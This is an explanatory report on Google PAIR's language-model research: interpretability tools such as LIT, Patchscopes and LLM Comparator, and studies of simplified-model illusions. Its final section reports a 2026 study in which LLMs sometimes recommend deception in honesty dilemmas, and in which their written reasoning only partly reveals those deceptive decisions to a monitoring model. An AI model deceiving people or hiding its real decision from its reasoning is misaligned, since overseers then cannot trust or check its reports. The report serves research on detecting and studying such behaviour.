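PAIR's turn to LLMs probably began under Viégas and Wattenberg, before Dixon and Terry took over, so the change of leadership is unlikely to have caused it. The engineers at the March 2021 workshop had already been building prototypes with prompts for several months. *AI Chains* appeared in October 2021, the same month as *GenLine and GenForm* (Jiang, Toh and colleagues, 2021), which presented two tools for using language models inside a code editor.

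Terry and Cai co-wrote both papers as well as the PromptMaker study, whose seven authors all signed as members of the "PAIR team". Terry was therefore central to this research well before he is known to have been co-lead. Other leaders supported it too. Jiang and colleagues thanked Holbrook for helping to make the August sprint possible, and Dixon and Morris for comments on the paper. The technology is a likelier cause than any change of leader. OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that a single model could do many tasks from a prompt, and Jiang and colleagues named it as one of the advances that made their approach possible.

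Nine of the ten papers on Terry's Google Research page concern language models, and the tenth concerns image generators. This roughly indicates how far the turn to language models went, but not when it started, because none of the papers is older than 2023. Cai's page adds little, since eight of its ten papers are the same. On Cai's website, the news list's entries from 2018 to 2020 feature music composition, AI tools for doctors, and explanations of machine learning. The next research paper it mentions is PromptMaker, in March 2022.

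Dixon and Terry made LLMs a more prominent part of how PAIR presented itself. They built the 2023 theme around generative AI, and in July 2025 Dixon's slides described both the group's human-AI interaction research and its machine learning research as having "a recent focus" on LLMs. However, the undated front page of Google PAIR's website still describes its work as being about machine learning in general. Dixon still called himself co-lead of PAIR in the July 2025 slides, so he gave up the role between then and August 2026.

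## Experiments and software for looking inside language models

PAIR's interpretability research changed less than its design research after the founders handed over the group. Its main tool for examining models dates from 2020, when Viégas and Wattenberg were still in charge, and later versions extended it to LLMs. The group's newer experiments still study hidden representations, as TCAV did in 2018. The biggest change is that a newer method has a language model describe in words what a hidden representation contains, whereas researchers using TCAV tested for one concept at a time.

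### The Learning Interpretability Tool

PAIR developed the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) with Google's Language team, according to Google Research's 2020 post *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*. Google Research described LIT as building on lessons from the What-If Tool, which had not addressed problems specific to language models. LIT runs in a web browser. Users load a model and a set of examples, look for interesting cases, see which words influenced a prediction, and edit the text to test a hunch.

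In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) used the tool to check how well a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative handled negation. The model had correctly classified all 56 reviews they found containing the word "not". They then examined a negative one, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." A salience map, which shades each word by its estimated influence on the prediction, highlighted "not" and "ultimate". The model rated the sentence strongly positive when "not" was removed, and mildly positive when "ultimate" was replaced with "worst". It was evidently responding to the combination of words and not just to "not".

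LIT could also reveal problems that an overall accuracy score hides. In another test, a model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. When the right answer was a worker in a mostly male occupation, the model got 83% of male pronouns right but only 37.5% of female ones.

*LIT v0.5 Release* (Wang, 2022) announced version 0.5 of LIT on 6 December 2022, about two months before the first record of Terry as PAIR's co-lead. The "L" now stood for "Learning", because the tool also handled images and tables. It could load up to 100,000 examples, compared with about 10,000 in 2020. The previous version had already added TCAV and preliminary support for images and tables, according to PAIR's *Releases*. Version 0.5 also had a new data display inspired by Facets Dive, one of the tools from PAIR's launch. The release thus largely continued the founders' work.

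The larger change came with version 1.1, which added Sequence Salience, a feature for LLMs. The user runs a prompt and selects part of the answer, and the tool highlights the parts of the prompt that influenced it most. It estimates this influence from gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if the numbers representing each piece of the prompt changed slightly. Because prompts can be long, the tool can combine the scores by word, sentence, line or paragraph. In an example from Dixon's 2025 slides, the highlighting helps the user find a mistake in the prompt.

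Tenney, Kahng, Dixon and three colleagues described the feature in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024). They wanted to better understand when the salience scores correctly predict changes in a model's behaviour. A highlighted sentence is therefore a good place to start, but the user still has to edit it and rerun the prompt to find out whether it mattered.

The latest release of LIT, 1.3.1, came out on 20 December 2024, according to Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024). On the package page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, the developers still describe the tool as "under active development by a small team", but this is weak evidence because Tenney and colleagues used the same phrase in 2020. Stronger evidence is that by 2026 PAIR had archived its tools Facets and LLM Comparator on its code page, but not LIT. PAIR has apparently not retired LIT, but nearly two years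 without a release suggests that development has slowed considerably.

### Reading hidden representations with Patchscopes

Salience scores can show which words influenced a model's output, but not how the model represented them internally. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, including Dixon, proposed using an LLM's own ability to write descriptions to explain these internal representations.

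A researcher first runs the model on a source text, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and copies the hidden representation of the last word at one layer. The researcher then runs it on a second text, which lists a few names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" in Dixon's version, and ends with a placeholder, "x". When this run reaches the chosen layer, the researcher replaces the hidden representation of "x" with the copied one. The model then follows the pattern and describes whatever the copied numbers represent.

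Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this with Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot model, copying from a different layer each time. When they copied the representation from either of the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales alone. When they copied from layer 4, it described a title held by queens, and from layer 5, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. From layer 6, it named Diana and gave her dates. The model apparently took several layers to combine "Wales" with the words before it.

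The description can contain information that the copied representation did not, because the model keeps computing after the swap and can add facts it learned in training, such as the years of Diana's birth and death. A Patchscope therefore shows what a model can recover from a representation, and the researchers avoided claiming that the representation stores everything in the answer.

The method also generalizes earlier ones that project hidden representations onto the vocabulary. At its last layer, an LLM multiplies the hidden representation *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row for every token (a word or part of a word) that it can produce. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token:

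*p* = softmax(*Wh*)

The "logit lens" applies this formula to a hidden representation from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. The "tuned lens" first adjusts the representation with a simple learned function *f*, which gives softmax(*W f*(*h*)). Both are equivalent to a Patchscope that inserts the representation at the final layer, where almost no computation remains. By inserting it earlier and changing the second text, a researcher can prompt the model for a description or a particular fact rather than only the next token.

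Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the methods on four LLMs. From layer 10 onwards, a Patchscope that prompted the model to repeat a token predicted the model's eventual output better than the logit lens or the tuned lens. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens, and the tuned lens did slightly better.

The team also tested whether a Patchscope could extract a fact about something, such as a country's currency, from the hidden representation of its name. They compared it with a linear probe trained for each task. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six of the 12 tasks and significantly less accurate on one. In identifying a company's chief executive, it was right 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe.

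These figures probably exaggerate the Patchscope's advantage. It counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens, for any choice of target layer, while the probe made only one prediction. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, very few for training a probe. The Patchscope needs no training data, which is still a practical advantage when examples are so scarce.

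Another experiment used Patchscopes to correct a model's mistakes. Vicuna 13B could often answer two simple questions separately but not when they were combined, as in "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The researchers took the hidden representation of the phrase about the company and inserted it into the part about the CEO. This produced the right answer for 50% of 46 such questions, compared with 19.57% for an ordinary prompt and 35.71% for a prompt telling the model to think step by step.

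The test conditions again favored the Patchscope. The team knew where to split each question and counted a success if any pair of layers worked, while the step-by-step prompt had only 20 tokens for both the reasoning and the answer. The researchers presented the result as a proof of concept.

Dixon was still teaching Patchscopes in July 2025, along with probes and Sequence Salience. He also called sparse autoencoders, which find meaningful directions inside a model without human labels, a "hot topic in interpretability today".

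### When a simpler explanation fails

Many interpretability methods replace part of a model with something simpler that people can understand. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023), which came out a month before *Patchscopes*, showed that such a replacement can be accurate on familiar inputs and wrong on new ones. Dixon and Ghandeharioun were co-authors of both papers.

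The team trained small language models on sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, such as ([]){}. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. It does this through attention, computing a set of numbers at each position that determine which earlier positions to use.

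Friedman and colleagues simplified those numbers and left the rest of the model unchanged. In one version they kept only the few dimensions that captured most of the variation across 1,000 training sequences, a common way to chart a model's internal workings. They then compared the original and simplified models' predictions on several kinds of test.

Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to agree with the original almost every time when the order of opening and closing brackets was familiar from training. The simplified model often disagreed with the original on new orders, though the original was still nearly perfect. Anyone relying on the simplified model would therefore have underestimated the original's abilities.

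A different simplification, which forced the model to use only the highest-scoring earlier position, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on most tests but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, so it would have made the original look more capable than it was.

The problem also appeared in models that learned to complete Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java code did not reduce the match. The gap between languages was largest where the model had to copy a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on those names to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for an unfamiliar language.

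An explanation can therefore pass every test on familiar data and still fail to predict how a model will handle something new, even though people often want explanations for that purpose. The study is more relevant to probes like those in the founders' Harvard dashboard, because researchers fit them to a particular set of examples. It doesn't count directly against Patchscopes, which copy the whole hidden representation without compressing it. The models studied had only two or four layers, so it is unclear how often explanations fail this way in LLMs.

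Members of the group had raised this caution before. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2021 paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which both of PAIR's founders co-wrote. They also cite PAIR's Explorable on grokking as evidence that small networks can learn different methods for the same arithmetic task. A full explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another trained on the same task. According to the abstract on Google Research's page for Dixon, it "isn't yet clear" how to apply the Explorable's techniques to the largest models.

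### Comparing answers and tracing training data

PAIR also studied language models without interpreting their hidden representations. Developers often test a new LLM by giving it and an older one the same prompts and having another LLM judge the answers. This can produce thousands of scores with no clear reason for them. *LLM Comparator* (2024), by Kahng, Terry, Dixon and others, introduced a tool that groups the scores by type of prompt, summarizes the judge's reasons and lets the user read the answers side by side.

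The worked example in PAIR's *LLM Comparator* compares two versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The judge preferred version 1.1 to 1.0 on most types of prompt, mainly for the amount of detail in its answers. The newer model also used more bulleted lists and never began an answer with "Sure", whereas the older one often did. The tool can't show whether these are real improvements or just a style the judge likes, so the developer has to decide. The judge's choice can also depend on which answer comes first. PAIR archived the code on 12 February 2026, two years after introducing the tool, so people can still use it but PAIR no longer develops it there.

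Agile classifiers use an LLM to sort text into categories, such as acceptable and abusive comments. Developers adapt a small part of the model with their own labelled examples, and Google Research reported good results with as few as 80. The LLM needs so few because it has already learned from a huge amount of text. A small website could build a filter for a new kind of harassment within a day. These methods won a competition to identify and explain sexist comments. That is useful outside evidence that they work, but it doesn't show that 80 examples are enough for every task.

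With a dataset that small, a few wrong labels can do a lot of damage. PAIR researchers looked for them with training data attribution, a technique meant to identify the training examples that caused a particular output. In a test Dixon describes, they added errors to a dataset, found the examples that conflicted most with a separate set of checked data, and removed or relabelled them. The model's performance then improved significantly.

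By July 2025, Dixon's list of PAIR tools included TrackStar, which is also for training data attribution. Its code repository is called "pretraining-tda", so it is presumably meant for the much larger collections of text that LLMs first learn from. LIT had been used for a similar purpose in 2020, when Tenney and colleagues investigated a false statement in a model's news summary by searching the training data for similar passages. They found several with the same wording. Attribution is meant to establish the cause of such an error, which similar wording can only suggest.

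### Reasoning and honesty in 2026

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) combined the study of hidden representations with tests of behaviour to investigate whether LLMs become more honest when they reason before answering. The paper does not mention PAIR and lists its Google authors under Google DeepMind, but Yuan had worked on LIT and Ghandeharioun on Patchscopes. Dixon and Wattenberg are also co-authors, so Wattenberg's collaboration with members of the group continued after their joint work in 2023.

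The team wrote a set of dilemmas called DoubleBind, in which being honest has a bad consequence. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and telling the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model must recommend either correcting the manager or accepting the praise. The researchers also adapted dilemmas from an existing collection. They tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families. They first had each model answer immediately, then had it reason for up to 64 sentences. They also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

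The open models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, but less often when honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the amount made little difference. The researchers cite earlier experiments that found the opposite in people, who tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

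To test the obvious explanation, that the content of the written reasoning leads the models to honesty, the team removed the final decision from Gemma 27B's reasoning and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess it. Gemini guessed correctly about 97% of the time when the decision was honest but only 53% when it was deceptive. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the text is an unreliable guide to the decision. That is true for deceptive decisions, but the sample was half honest and half deceptive, so Gemini guessed correctly about 75% of the time overall. The written reasoning therefore contained substantial information about the decision.

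Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so almost any disturbance, including a long stretch of reasoning, tends to push a model back towards honesty. Rewording the dilemma or running the model again reversed deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones. Some of that difference would be expected anyway, because a model that usually recommends honesty will probably do so on a second attempt, whatever it answered first.

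A more direct test supported the geometric explanation well in some models and much less in others. The researchers took two runs with the same recommendation and moved in small steps from the final hidden representation of one to that of the other, checking whether the recommendation changed on the way. In Gemma 3 12B, it stayed the same on all 192 paths between honest answers but on only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. The gap was wider in Olmo 3 7B, at 100% and 49.7%. In the smallest Gemma and Qwen models, the recommendation stayed the same on every path, honest or deceptive, until the researchers added random noise.

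The practical lesson is also limited because the models were advising on a choice between two options. A model that recommends honesty to someone else might still deceive people when pursuing its own task.
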